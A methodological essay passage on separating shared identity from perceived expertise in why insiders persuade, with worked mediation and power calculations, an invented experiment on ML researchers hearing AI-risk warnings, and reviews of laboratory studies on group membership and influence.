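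Researchers who use real messengers face a related problem. Naming Geoffrey Hinton fixes thousands of background details for readers who know who he is, but researchers cannot randomly assign his profession. They can, however, randomly mention or omit a true fact, such as a messenger's years of training language models. Dafoe and colleagues call this a selective-history design. It avoids deception, but readers who already know the fact will not respond to it, and those who don't may infer other things about the messenger from it.

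### Why adjusting for credibility ratings fails

Many researchers try to solve the problem afterwards. They ask participants to rate the messenger's credibility, then use a regression to compare people who gave similar ratings. If the insider still persuades more, they attribute the remaining difference to shared identity. This is a form of mediation analysis, which divides an effect into an indirect part that runs through an intermediate variable (the mediator, here perceived credibility) and a direct part that does not. The procedure has two problems.

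Participants were randomly assigned a messenger, but how credible they found her was not randomized. An ML researcher who already worried about AI will probably both rate a colleague who warns about it as more credible and agree more with the warning. The regression treats that whole association as the effect of credibility.

Suppose credibility is rated without error. Hearing from a colleague raises credibility by 0.5 points, each point of credibility adds 0.5 points of agreement, and loyalty to the group directly adds another 0.2. The total effect is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.45. Now suppose that, because of prior worry, people who saw the same messenger differ by 0.9 points of agreement, rather than 0.5, for each point of credibility. The regression will then estimate the direct effect of identity as 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, although the true effect is 0.2. Asking for the ratings before the warning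 prevents agreement from raising credibility, but it does not remove the influence of prior worry.

The other problem is that ratings are never perfect. Participants misread questions, hurry, or use the same scale differently. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose identity raises credibility by 0.5 standard deviations and affects persuasion only through credibility, one for one, so its true direct effect is zero. Suppose also that the ratings have a reliability of 0.7 among people who saw the same messenger.

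If one of those people rates the messenger a point higher than another does, he finds her only 0.7 points more credible on average, because the other 0.3 is noise. So the regression estimates that each rated point adds 0.7 points of persuasion. Noise cancels out over many people, so the average rating is still 0.5 points higher for the colleague. The regression subtracts 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 from the total effect of 0.5, which leaves a "direct effect of identity" of 0.15, although none exists.

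Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* about a reliability of 0.80, which researchers usually consider acceptable. The estimated indirect effect would be about 20 per cent too small, and in simple models the direct effect would be too large by the same amount. In the example above, that would produce a false identity effect of 0.10.

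A larger sample does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If other influences on persuasion add as much variation as credibility does, the false effect of 0.15 would be statistically significant in about 15 per cent of studies with 200 participants and about 82 per cent of studies with 2,000.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which are correlated because both rise in hot weather. In a simulated summer of 120 days, the correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature brought it to roughly zero, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left it at 0.33. In 92 per cent of 10,000 simulated summers, ice cream sales still seemed related to deaths after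 controlling for these ratings.

Researchers can correct for unreliability if they know how large it is. In the example, dividing 0.35 by 0.7 recovers the true 0.5. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the underlying quantity from several questions, although Schuler and colleagues note that corrected estimates can be less precise. None of these methods accounts for the worry the ML researcher already had before he read anything.

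The two errors can bias the result in opposite directions. Noisy ratings can produce a false identity effect, while prior worry can hide a real one, and readers can't tell from a published regression which error was larger. Both errors could affect Clark and Maass's adjusted result.

### Checking only that identity changes credibility

Some researchers skip the regression and test only whether hearing from an insider raises perceived credibility. They name credibility as a likely reason for the insider's success if it does, and rule credibility out if it doesn't. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, reviewed 487 empirical articles from three leading political science journals. Of the 161 that tested an explanation for an effect, roughly 40 per cent used this kind of check, while only 16 articles used formal mediation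 analysis.

Blackwell and colleagues prove that when researchers have randomised only the treatment, the check can neither establish an explanation nor rule one out. Even with unlimited data, the results would be consistent with a positive, negative or zero indirect effect, because averages hide people who react in opposite ways.

Suppose that among 100 ML researchers, seeing a colleague's name makes 30 find the messenger credible who otherwise would not, and makes another 30 stop finding her credible because they think their field is full of hype. The average effect on credibility is zero. But if the first 30 agree with people they find credible, and the second 30 judge only the arguments, agreement still rises by 30 points, entirely because of credibility. Suppose instead that 40 start finding her credible and 10 stop, an average gain of 30 points. If credibility affects agreement only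 among those 10, the change in credibility reduces agreement by 10 points.

The check is more useful if the treatment can change credibility in only one direction. If no ML researcher trusts a messenger less for being a colleague, an average change of zero means nobody's view changed, so credibility cannot be the explanation. A positive average would not show that credibility is the explanation, because the researchers whose view of the messenger improved may not care about credibility.

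Blackwell and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which people read and summarised the story of an immigrant or a transgender person, which reduced prejudice by about 3 percentage points. The exercise also raised concern about the group's suffering by 4 points, so concern seemed a plausible reason for the drop in prejudice. The data were consistent with an indirect effect through concern anywhere between −39 and +50 points. Assuming that the exercise never reduced anyone's concern narrowed the range to between −5 and +4. That assumption looked doubtful, because the estimated effect on concern was negative for some kinds of participants.

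I expect ML researchers to be at least as divided about their colleagues, given how far apart the academics and safety researchers in Field's survey were. Such divisions also limit the placebo tests of Dafoe and colleagues. Information equivalence requires that no participant's background beliefs change, but a placebo test compares averages, so it can miss changes that cancel out. A failed test is still good evidence of a problem.

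### Stating or withholding credentials

If measuring expertise afterwards is not enough, the researcher can control what people learn about it. Political scientists do this with a factorial design, an experiment that varies two or more features independently so that every combination occurs. They randomly assign the messenger's group and whether the audience is given strong credentials for her, weak credentials, or no information about her expertise.

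The design yields three quantities. *A*(*g*, *c*) is the percentage who agree with the warning when the messenger belongs to group *g* and the information about credentials is *c*.

- Total effect of identity = *A*(insider, withheld) − *A*(outsider, withheld)
- Controlled direct effect at credentials *c* = *A*(insider, *c*) − *A*(outsider, *c*)
- Eliminated effect at credentials *c* = total effect − controlled direct effect at *c*

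The total effect includes whatever people infer about a messenger from her group. The controlled direct effect is the part of the insider's advantage that remains when both messengers have the same stated credentials, and the eliminated effect is the part that disappears. Estimating these effects doesn't require credibility ratings, so noise and prior worry cannot distort them in the way described above.

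It is tempting to call the eliminated effect the part of identity's influence that works through expertise. That is only partly right. Let *m* stand for the stated credentials, and let *M*(1) and *M*(0) be the credentials a person would assume for an insider and an outsider if nobody stated any. Let *Y*(*t*, *m*) be that person's agreement with a messenger of type *t* (1 for insider, 0 for outsider) and credentials *m*. Averaged over people, the eliminated effect equals

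[*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))] + {[*Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))] − [*Y*(1, *m*) − *Y*(0, *m*)]}

The first bracket is the indirect effect. It keeps the messenger an insider and changes only her assumed credentials, from those people would assume for an outsider to those they assume for an insider. The part in curly brackets is an interaction. It compares the insider's advantage when she has the credentials people would assume for an outsider with her advantage when she has the credentials the researcher stated. If that advantage varies with credentials, the interaction can be large even when people infer nothing about credentials from the messenger's group.

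The design cannot separate shared identity from expertise. *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) points out that even randomising both the treatment and the mediator is not enough to identify a mechanism. Showing that credentials persuade people is not enough either. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, notes that changing the mediator can have an effect even when the treatment does not influence the mediator. Strong credentials might make all messengers equally more persuasive and have nothing to do with why colleagues are persuasive.

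### An invented test on ML researchers

In a hypothetical experiment, ML researchers read a warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The warning comes from either an ML researcher or a nuclear safety engineer, who has either strong credentials (ten years of studying how AI systems fail) or weak ones (no previous work on the subject). The table gives invented results for the percentage who agree with the warning.

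| Credentials | From an ML researcher | From a nuclear engineer | Advantage of the ML researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 54 | 42 | 12 |
| Strong | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Weak | 40 | 35 | 5 |

The total effect of identity is 12 points. The controlled direct effect is 4 points with strong credentials and 5 with weak ones, so the eliminated effect is 8 or 7 points respectively. The 8 is also the difference between the 14 points that strong credentials add to agreement with the engineer and the 6 they add to agreement with the colleague. A campaigner could safely conclude that giving both messengers strong credentials would close two thirds of the gap, because the experiment randomly assigned the information that audiences received.

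It is much harder to say why the gap closes. Perhaps ML researchers assume that their colleagues know the subject. If 70 per cent of them would guess that the colleague has strong credentials, and the rest that she has weak ones, agreement with her should be 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 when her credentials are withheld. If only a third would guess that the engineer has strong credentials, agreement with him should be 56/3 + 2 × 35/3 = 42. Both figures match the table. If this explanation is right, the indirect effect is about 7 points, and most of the colleague's advantage comes from competence that the audience assumed she had.

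Alternatively, ML researchers might assume that both messengers have the same middling credentials. Excellent credentials might convince them, and poor ones might put them off, whoever the messenger is, so loyalty to a colleague would matter most when credentials are middling. The colleague's advantage would be 12 points at middling credentials and 4 or 5 at the extremes. This would also produce the table exactly, even though nobody inferred anything about competence from group membership and the indirect effect is zero.

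Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, propose a way to tell such accounts apart. They add a separate group of participants who see the messenger and guess the withheld fact instead of answering the main question. In the invented test, this group would guess whether the messenger has studied AI failures. Guesses of 70 and 33 per cent for the two messengers would support the first account, and identical guesses would support the second. The researcher could also tell participants that both messengers have middling credentials. An advantage of about 5 points would then favour the first account, and an advantage of 12 points the second.

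Aklin and colleagues tried their method in late 2025 with about 4,500 people, who judged imaginary candidates for mayor. The fact they withheld was the candidate's party. Participants guessed that 70 per cent of black candidates and 30 per cent of white ones were Democrats, and most of the effect of race on their choices ran through these guesses. The team had predicted that the effect of political experience would also run through party. Part of that effect did disappear when participants learned the candidate's party, but the indirect effects were tiny, so it would have been wrong to read the eliminated effect as mediation.

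The extra group brings back some assumptions. People who assume that colleagues are the experts must respond to credentials the same way as otherwise similar people who don't assume this. A guessed credential must also affect people as much as one they read. Aklin and colleagues check both assumptions by using the guesses to reconstruct the results for the group that saw no party label, as the two sums above reconstruct 54 and 42. Many of the reconstructions matched the actual results, but those for Democrats' views of black and white candidates overstated the effect of race, so at least one assumption probably failed there.

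The remaining 4 points in the invented test do not measure shared identity alone either. ML researchers might think a colleague has less reason to exaggerate, or value the same ten years of study more in her case. To separate motives from loyalty, the researcher would also have to state or withhold information about the messenger's motives, such as whether she owns shares in an AI company.

A small controlled direct effect does not show that identity is unimportant, because most real warnings give only a name and a job title, and the audience assumes the rest. Aklin and colleagues warn that researchers who report only the controlled effect will underestimate the effect of the feature they care about. They cite evidence that effects in such experiments tend to shrink as researchers add details to the description.

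ML researchers may also skim past the line about ten years of study. The advantage with credentials stated would then stay close to 12 points, and the eliminated effect would be near zero even if expertise matters a great deal. To check for this, a separate group should read the line and then rate both messengers' knowledge.

Finally, the researcher could show the same two messengers to nuclear engineers, for whom the other messenger is the insider. Suppose the ML researcher wins by 12 points among ML researchers and by 2 among nuclear engineers (these numbers are also invented). If both audiences give her the same credit for knowing AI, and each favours its own side equally, then her expertise is worth 7 points and shared identity 5, because 7 + 5 = 12 and 7 − 5 = 2. Professions cannot be assigned at random, however, so the audiences may differ in other ways. If ML researchers think that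 only ML knowledge is relevant, as Turner would expect, the calculation will include the effect of that belief in its estimate for shared identity.

### How many people and how many messengers

A test like this needs far more participants than most researchers expect. By the usual standard, a study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect it is looking for, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. If about half the participants agree, each group's percentage has a variance of 0.25/*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the group. To detect a difference *d* between two groups, the required number per group is

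*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / *d*²

For a difference of 8 percentage points, this is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0064, or about 613 people per group.

The eliminated effect is a difference between two differences, so it depends on four percentages and has twice the variance of a single difference. Replacing the 2 in the formula with a 4 gives about 1,225 people per group. With four groups instead of two, the total rises from about 1,230 people to 4,900. The full six-group design in the table would need 7,350.

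Few researchers could recruit 4,900 ML researchers, since at Field's response rate of about one in ten that would take 49,000 invitations. With 100 people per group, the margin of error around the 8 points would be about 20 points either way. So when a small study finds "no difference" in how much identity matters with and without credentials, that is usually weak evidence that there is none.

With 1,225 people per group, the 4-point advantage at strong credentials would still be uncertain, with a plausible range of about 0 to 8 points. The usual 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 2,450 people per group.

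Measuring opinions beforehand reduces the number of participants needed. If participants rate their agreement on a numerical scale before and after the warning, and the two answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answer cuts the variance by about half, and 625 people per group are enough. Unlike a credibility rating, the earlier answer is safe to adjust for because the messenger cannot have influenced it. However, people who have just stated an opinion may be less willing to change it.

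An experiment needs several messengers from each profession, however many participants it has. With only one ML researcher and one nuclear engineer, a gap in persuasiveness could come from any other difference between them, such as fame, age or a likeable photograph. Suppose messengers within a profession differ in persuasiveness by a standard deviation of 5 points, for reasons unrelated to the profession. The gap between one ML researcher and one engineer will then have a standard deviation of about 7 points (5 × √2) across pairs, even with a million participants. With ten messengers from each profession, the standard deviation of the gap between the two averages falls to about 2 points.

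Researchers who invent their messengers can give the same name, photograph and text to both professions, which removes most of these differences. They still need several messengers, because the profession may matter more for one person than another. The outsiders should also come from more than one field. A nuclear engineer may remind readers of Chernobyl, just as the wounded president may have won their sympathy, while an aviation safety expert or a drug regulator would bring different associations. The analysis has to treat the messengers as a sample, like the participants, or it will overstate how well results from two or three messengers generalize to others.

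## Laboratory experiments on group membership and competence

By the early 1980s, social psychologists were testing in the laboratory whether people listen more to members of their own group. By 2000, sociologists were varying group membership and competence in the same experiment. Most of these experiments had fewer than 30 people in each experimental group, too few to measure a small effect. But the researchers controlled almost everything participants knew about the messenger, and some recorded what participants did as well as what they said.

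### Dissenters from inside and outside the group

Clark and Maass exposed participants to majority and minority views on abortion at the same time. When the minority came from the participants' own group, participants moved towards its view in private and towards the majority's view in public. Minorities from outside the group who argued for abortion had no effect on private opinions, and those who argued against it made participants more favourable to abortion.

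Competence does not easily explain that last result, because people should ignore a speaker they think is ignorant. Participants who moved the other way may have thought that the outsiders' interests opposed theirs, as in Bonomi's account of backlash, or wanted some distance from such people, and better credentials would not remove either reason.

Participants rated the insiders as more credible, and those who found the minority more credible changed their minds more. Clark and Maass then controlled for credibility, and the insiders still had more influence. This supports only the conclusion that, among people who gave similar ratings, those who heard insiders tended to move further. It does not establish that loyalty explains the remaining difference, because ratings contain error and nobody randomised how credible the minority seemed. Also, if the scale measured knowledge better than motives,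 suspicion of the outsiders' motives would look like loyalty.

Maass, Clark and Gerald Haberkorn had already tested in 1982 whether outsiders persuade less because they seem less competent or because they seem to have something to gain. Conservative men discussed abortion with either men or women who took a liberal view. The women had less influence, and the conservative men thought the women had more of a personal stake in the question. This gave some reason to think that perceived motives matter. A man who discounts a woman's opinion because he thinks she has a stake need not think she knows less than he does, so a medical degree might not help her much.

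If insiders persuade because people believe them, their advantage should persist when people give their opinions in private. Clark and Maass found that it did, but Martin found that insiders were more persuasive in public while outsiders did as well or better in private. Given Martin's results, much of the insiders' advantage may come from people's reluctance to face the social consequences of agreeing publicly with a rival group.

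In *Ingroup and outgroup minorities*, Martin asked 68 British fourteen-year-olds for their views on a grant for pupils, before and after they read a text arguing for a minority position. He attributed the text to pupils at either their own school or a school they discriminated against. The effects again differed between public and private answers. The topic was a good choice because pupils at the rival school would know about as much about the grant as classmates, and gain about as much from it. That leaves less room for real differences in competence or self-interest, although pupils who look down on a school may well think its pupils are stupid.

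In *Minority influence and 'trivial' social categorization* (Martin, 1988), participants belonged to groups formed on a trivial basis. Members of a participant's own group had more public influence than outsiders only when participants also believed that they were similar to the rest of their group. Similarity could matter because it makes the group feel real, as Turner would say. But it also gives a listener a sensible reason to pay attention, since the opinion of someone who resembles her is a clue to what she would think if she looked into the question.

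A group's reputation also affects how much influence its members have. The first experiment in *The effects of ingroup outgroup membership on minority influence* (1992) replicated the insiders' advantage. In the second, the researcher gave the participants' own group a positive image and the other group a negative one, or the reverse. Insiders had more influence when their group had the positive image, and outsiders had more when theirs did. An experiment that compares a respected in-group with a less respected out-group may therefore be measuring the effect of respect. A good image probably includes being thought clever or well informed, so perceived competence could partly explain the reversal.

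Outsiders can also have an advantage because people expect them to disagree. *The effects of categorically based expectations on minority influence* describes two studies, one using written scenarios and the other simulated work teams with two insiders and one outsider. People responded best when the outsider was the one who disagreed, whether or not the difference between the groups was relevant to the task. Outsiders with a minority opinion may therefore be more influential than insiders in a mixed team. Turner starts from the same expectation but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks an insider's disagreement is influential because it is unexpected and unsettling. An unsettled team may sometimes reconsider the question and sometimes just resent the dissenter.

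### Partners who disagree

None of these experiments randomised the dissenters' competence separately from their group. Sociologists who study status have a standard procedure that makes it easier to do so. A participant sits alone at a computer and believes he is working with a partner elsewhere. The screen shows two-coloured rectangles, and he judges which colour covers more area. He gives a first answer, sees the partner's answer, and gives a final one.

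A program plays the partner and disagrees with the participant's first answer in about 20 of 25 rounds. The researchers count how often he keeps his own answer, which they call "staying". The rectangles are deliberately ambiguous, so he has little to go on except what he has been told about the partner. The researchers can randomly assign whether he is told that the partner is good or bad at the task and, separately, whether he is told that the partner belongs to his group.

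Barnum and Markovsky used this procedure to vary group membership alone. Their participants, all male students, chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The computer told some that they and their partner both preferred Klee, and others that they preferred Klee and their partner preferred Kandinsky. It told a third group nothing about painters.

The men kept their own answer in 56 per cent of disagreements with a fellow admirer of Klee and 63 per cent of disagreements with an admirer of Kandinsky. Shared taste in painters therefore changed about one and a half answers out of 20. This is a small effect, but the men had never met the partner and had learned only minutes earlier that the group existed.

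Men who knew nothing about the partner's taste also stayed 63 per cent of the time, so insiders gained influence and outsiders lost none. Bonomi's readers did the reverse, penalising outsiders without rewarding insiders. In both studies, a consistent Bayesian should have treated the unknown partner as something between an insider and an outsider, which here would mean staying about 60 per cent of the time. But the observed figure is only about one and a half standard errors above that, so the difference could easily be chance. The unknown partner was presumably also a student at the same university, and some of the men may have seen him as an insider anyway.

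Afterwards the men rated their partner's ability at the task from 0 to 100. They gave the fellow admirer of Klee 55 on average, the unknown partner 47 and the admirer of Kandinsky 46. Self-categorization theorists would expect this difference. The result also shows how hard it is to vary shared identity without also changing perceived expertise, even when the group has almost nothing to do with the task.

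The evidence for this is weak, however. The difference between the two Klee and Kandinsky partners was significant only in a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The men gave their ratings after the task, so someone who had gone along with his partner for other reasons may have justified it by deciding that the partner was good. Taste in abstract painting may also be more relevant than it looks, since a man could reasonably suppose that someone who likes the same pictures also sees coloured shapes the way he does.

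The men in Barnum and Markovsky's experiment saw little difference in how similar insiders and outsiders were to them, rating the insider 35 out of 100 and the outsider 28. The differences between the three conditions were statistically significant only after Barnum and Markovsky divided the p-value by six, on the grounds that they had predicted one of six possible orderings. A stronger group identity might have had a larger effect.

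The analysis includes only 65 of the 98 men who took part. Barnum and Markovsky excluded 23 for saying that correct answers mattered little to them or that they had paid little attention to the partner's choices. This seems reasonable, since the theory applies only to people who are trying to solve a problem together. But group membership might also change how much attention people pay to the partner. Among the men who remained, attention averaged 84 out of 100 for the insider and 63 for the outsider. Excluding inattentive men therefore removed some of the people whom an outsider influenced least.

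These exclusions probably made both partners look more influential than they were, without creating the difference between them. An appendix counts 21 of them, with seven in the insider condition, six in the unknown-partner condition and eight in the outsider condition. If all 21 participants had ignored their partners completely, including them would raise staying to about 67 per cent with the insider and 73 per cent with the outsider, leaving the gap about the same. Barnum and Markovsky's own statistical correction for the exclusions only narrowed the gap from 7 points to 6.

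Oldmeadow, Platow and Foddy (2005), in *Task-Groups as Self-Categories*, measured willingness to consider a partner's decisions as an outcome. Each of 42 Australian students had a fellow university student as a partner, and some were told that the study compared teams of university students with teams from technical colleges. These students thought it more important to take their partner's decisions into account than the others did (5.9 versus 5.1 on a seven-point scale), but they were no more influenced by the partner. The researchers suggest that the comparison may also have made them more confident in their own answers, because it hinted that university students were better at teamwork.

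In a second experiment, 69 students worked with a partner from another university. Half first listed things that students at their own university do well, badly, rarely and often, and the other half listed things that they did personally. Among those who identified strongly with their university, thinking about the university raised staying from 64 to 81 per cent. Among those who identified weakly, it made no reliable difference. Knowing which group an audience belongs to therefore helps little in predicting how they will treat an outsider, unless one also knows how much the group means to them.

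### Group membership and skill together

Will Kalkhoff and Christopher Barnum varied competence and group membership together in an experiment in 2000, which Beavan (2024) summarises in *Effects of Group Status and Identity Alignment on Social Influence*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland. Participants worked with two simulated partners, who could have more or less education than they did and could share or not share their preference for one of two artists. Better-educated partners and partners who shared the participant's preference had advantages of similar size, and these added up when participants knew both facts about a partner.

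That is what the additive theory predicts. But Oldmeadow, Collett and Little (2008), in *Bridging the Gap*, noticed that the insiders' advantage was highly significant among better-educated partners and only marginally significant among less-educated ones. They took this as a hint that shared identity strengthens the effect of status rather than simply adding to it.

It is a weak hint. If one advantage is 3 standard errors from zero and the other is 1.8, and both are measured equally precisely, the gap between them is only about 0.85 standard errors of the difference, well within chance. Education is also an imperfect measure of competence, since students may see other students as part of their group and people with more or less education as outsiders.

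Oldmeadow and colleagues proposed that shared identity matters when people have to guess whether someone's skill applies to the question at hand. Someone known to be good at the task itself will be influential whatever group she belongs to. If she is known only to be good at something else, listeners have to infer that she will be good at this task too, and they do so more readily for a member of their own group.

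Their first experiment tested the easy case, where no inference is needed. Sixty students estimated 20 probabilities, such as the chance that a novel published in Britain sells more than 5,000 copies. The experimenter told each student they had scored 72 per cent. The students then answered again with another person's answers in front of them, which carried a mark of either 81 or 63 per cent. They had also read that person's handwritten opinion on banning smoking in pubs, which showed whether the person smoked.

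Oldmeadow and colleagues measured influence on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means copying the other person exactly. Students moved 0.33 towards someone who had outscored them and 0.19 towards someone who had scored worse. Sharing a smoking habit with that person made no reliable difference to how far they moved, although they felt closer to people who shared theirs.

With 57 usable participants, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of shared identity only if that effect was about 0.09 or larger, which is almost two thirds of the effect of the score. It could therefore have missed a moderate identity effect. A score of 81 in red at the top of the page is also far stronger evidence of competence than most audiences get about a messenger.

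### When the relevance of a skill is in doubt

The second experiment compared evidence of competence that was clearly relevant to the team task with evidence that was not. Sixty students at the University of Exeter, 15 in each of four groups, took a preliminary test and were told that they had scored 6 out of 25 while their partner had scored 22. Half of them judged patterns of black and white squares, much like the team task that followed. The other half guessed the meaning of words in an ancient language, which had no obvious connection with the team task.

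The partner either shared an identity with the student or did not. A partner who did was taking the same degree and had typical student tastes in music, food and films. The figures are the proportion of disagreements in which students switched to the partner's answer.

| Partner's proven skill | Shared identity | No shared identity | Effect of shared identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the task | 0.54 | 0.63 | −0.09 |
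| Irrelevant to the task | 0.52 | 0.36 | +0.16 |

Students followed the partner who shared their identity noticeably more when the skill was irrelevant, but when it was relevant, the difference between the two partners was small enough to be chance. Having a relevant skill raised influence from 0.36 to 0.63 for partners without a shared identity, but hardly mattered for partners with one. Oldmeadow and colleagues conclude that shared identity "bridges the gap" between skill in one area and influence in another.

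If this holds outside the laboratory, the ML colleague who has never studied AI risk resembles the insider with the irrelevant skill. Her colleagues know that she is good at something else, and they may let that count when she talks about AI risk. The nuclear engineer's influence would depend on whether the audience thinks reactor safety is relevant to AI, so he would do well to establish that first. This is a large extrapolation from experiments in which students looked at squares.

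The groups are too small for a precise estimate. The identity effect differs by 0.25 between the two rows of the table, but with 15 people in each cell the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.06 to 0.44. An experiment this small gives a significant result only if the observed difference is at least about 0.19, so significant results from such experiments tend to overstate the effect. If the true difference is half the observed one, a repeat would need about 66 people in each cell to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it.

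The shared-identity condition also differed from the other in several ways. Students in it first listed what people on their course do well, badly, rarely and often, while the others listed what they did personally. They then had a partner from their own course instead of a different one, and they learned more about her. Oldmeadow and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which of these differences mattered. Perhaps students trusted a partner more because they knew more about her, such as which films she liked.

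The partner's degree could have affected how participants interpreted her score. A chemistry student who learns that a partner from another department is brilliant at ancient words may assume that she studies languages and is talented only in that area. If a fellow chemist does equally well, he is more likely to conclude that she is clever in general. These inferences about competence would produce the pattern in the table without any group loyalty.

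It is also unclear how shared identity makes a speaker more credible. The Bayesian model with separate probabilities for knowledge and honesty multiplies the two, so trust helps most when the speaker is likely to know the subject. If shared identity works by increasing trust, it should have helped most when the partner's skill was relevant, but the students showed the opposite pattern. The model can fit this result if listeners take shared identity as a sign of knowledge only when they have no better evidence of what the speaker knows.

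The students' ratings do not support that revised explanation. They rated their partner as better at the squares when her skill was relevant (77 against 60 out of 100), but shared identity made no difference to this rating and did not reliably change how relevant they thought the first test was. Oldmeadow and colleagues reply that direct questions probably miss such a subtle effect. They may be right, but nobody has yet observed the step their explanation depends on.

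When asked how much their partner had influenced them, the students again reported an effect of relevance but none of identity, so their behaviour changed in a way that their answers did not show. Oldmeadow and colleagues found the reverse in the 2005 experiment with the rival technical colleges, where students said that their partner's views mattered more but then did not follow them more. A researcher who only asks people whether they would trust a member of their own group could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of shared identity.

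### Later tests with stronger group loyalties

In a 2016 paper with McLeer and Markovsky, Barnum, who had worked on the 2000 and 2007 experiments, still described how status and group membership affect each other as an unanswered question. Beavan studied this question in three online experiments with workers from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, she told all participants that they had an "analytic" style of perception. Each then worked with two invented partners, one analytic and one "holistic". A leaderboard showed that holistic people had done better at the task, so the partner who shared the participant's style always came from the group that had done worse.

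In the basic version, participants switched to the outsider's answer in 41 per cent of three-way disagreements and to the insider's in 25 per cent. Participants who first read an article designed to strengthen their attachment to the analytic group switched to the outsider's answer only 18 per cent of the time and to the insider's 36 per cent. The leaderboard ranked performance on the same task, so its relevance didn't depend on shared identity. Even so, identity apparently outweighed competence once people cared about the group.

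A simpler explanation is that Beavan may have raised the insiders' perceived expertise along with their shared identity. The article told analytic readers that they had "an innate ability to process information", which is a claim about competence. On an eight-point scale, its readers rated the insider's competence at 6.7 and the outsider's at 6.9, compared with 6.4 and 7.1 in the basic version. Beavan also analysed only 75 of the 144 participants and dropped many of the others because they did not remember the article or the partners' groups, so those who remained had taken in the message unusually well.

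In another condition, Beavan raised the stakes by guaranteeing participants only $1 instead of $5 and telling them they could earn the rest of a $10 maximum through their performance. She expected them to turn to the more competent partner, but they switched to the outsider only 22 per cent of the time and mostly kept their own answers. Paying people to be right does not seem to make them defer to competence, at least on a task where everybody is guessing.

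Her second experiment came closer to separating the two features. The groups were American states, and the leaderboard at random showed the participant's own state doing well or badly. Beavan analysed 107 people, of whom about half had read an article describing a threat to their state. The others gave these results:

| Partner | From a strong state | From a weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Same state as the participant | 0.29 | 0.22 |
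| Different state | 0.25 | 0.22 |

In this experiment, shared identity helped slightly when the partner was competent and not at all when she wasn't, which looks more like the multiplying model than a bridge. But the differences are tiny, and across the whole experiment the test statistics for competence and group membership were 1.78 and 1.39, both below the 1.98 required for significance in a conventional two-sided test.

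Another difficulty with the design is that a partner from the participant's own state always had the same standing as the participant. The 0.29 comes from people who had just learned that their own state did well, and the 0.25 from people who had just learned that theirs did badly, so participants' self-confidence differed as well as the partner's group. Researchers can avoid this by giving each partner an individual score, as Oldmeadow and colleagues did.

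Beavan's third experiment used race and gender, which participants may associate with ability, so a single label could again signal both identity and expected competence. She also had to drop 130 of 288 participants.

Other evidence on relevance is mixed. Beavan describes a 2003 experiment in which Oldmeadow and colleagues gave Australian students Australian or American partners who were either team captains or junior members. When rank was more relevant to the task, the students followed the high-ranking American more than the high-ranking Australian, which suggests that relevance can reduce or reverse an insider's advantage. But the students also thought Americans were more competent, so nationality again combined group membership with perceived competence. In the work-team studies, by contrast, it made no difference whether the groups' differences were relevant to the task.

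Barnum and Markovsky's result fits the bridging idea reasonably well, since a shared taste in painters had some effect on participants who knew nothing about their partner's skill, but it fits a plain additive theory equally well. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to vary the partner's group, the quality of her record and the relevance of that record independently. Oldmeadow and colleagues varied only group and relevance in their second experiment, where every partner had beaten the student by 22 to 6. They noted that nobody knew how people would treat an insider who had done badly at something irrelevant.

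## Studies of who gets counted as an expert

In the laboratory tasks, researchers usually told participants how able a partner was and then watched whose answers they followed. Other researchers have studied how people judge expertise in the first place. They keep a messenger's credentials or track record the same, vary the messenger's politics or values, and ask people how much the messenger knows. If people think someone on their own side knows more, shared identity persuades partly by raising perceived expertise.

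### The same CV with different conclusions

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked roughly 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend was planning to read a book about a disputed risk and wanted to know whether its author seemed a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. Each book was about climate change, the underground storage of nuclear waste, or laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Each invented author had a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another, and membership in the US National Academy of Sciences. Participants read a randomly assigned excerpt that described the risk as either high or low.

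The researchers had also measured each participant's values. People they called hierarchical individualists respect traditional authority and dislike interference with business, while egalitarian communitarians worry about inequality and favour collective action. When the climate scientist wrote that global warming was real and caused by humans, 88 per cent of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, against 23 per cent of hierarchical individualists. When he played down the risk, hierarchical individualists were more willing to accept him than egalitarian communitarians were. The two groups divided similarly on the other two topics.

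The study varied the scientist's position but did not label his group. Readers may have guessed his group from his conclusion and trusted him accordingly, or they may have just thought he was wrong. The question also combined knowledge with trustworthiness, so someone who said no may have considered him knowledgeable but untrustworthy.

Strong opinions alone could produce a gap this wide, even if readers ignored which group the scientist belongs to. In the Bayesian model, a reliable scientist reports the truth and an unreliable one is equally likely to say that a danger is real or that it isn't. Suppose two readers are both 80 per cent sure that a member of the National Academy is reliable, but one puts the chance that the danger is real at 95 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. If he says it is real, the first reader becomes 88 per cent sure that he is reliable and the second only 29 per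 cent.

Kahan and colleagues also found that people's values predicted what they thought most scientists believed. That makes sense if people count only the scientists they agree with as experts, because each side will then sincerely believe that the experts support it. An ML researcher who thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated could likewise discount colleagues who warn of one, and conclude that the real experts are not worried.

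### An accurate opponent and a like-minded guesser

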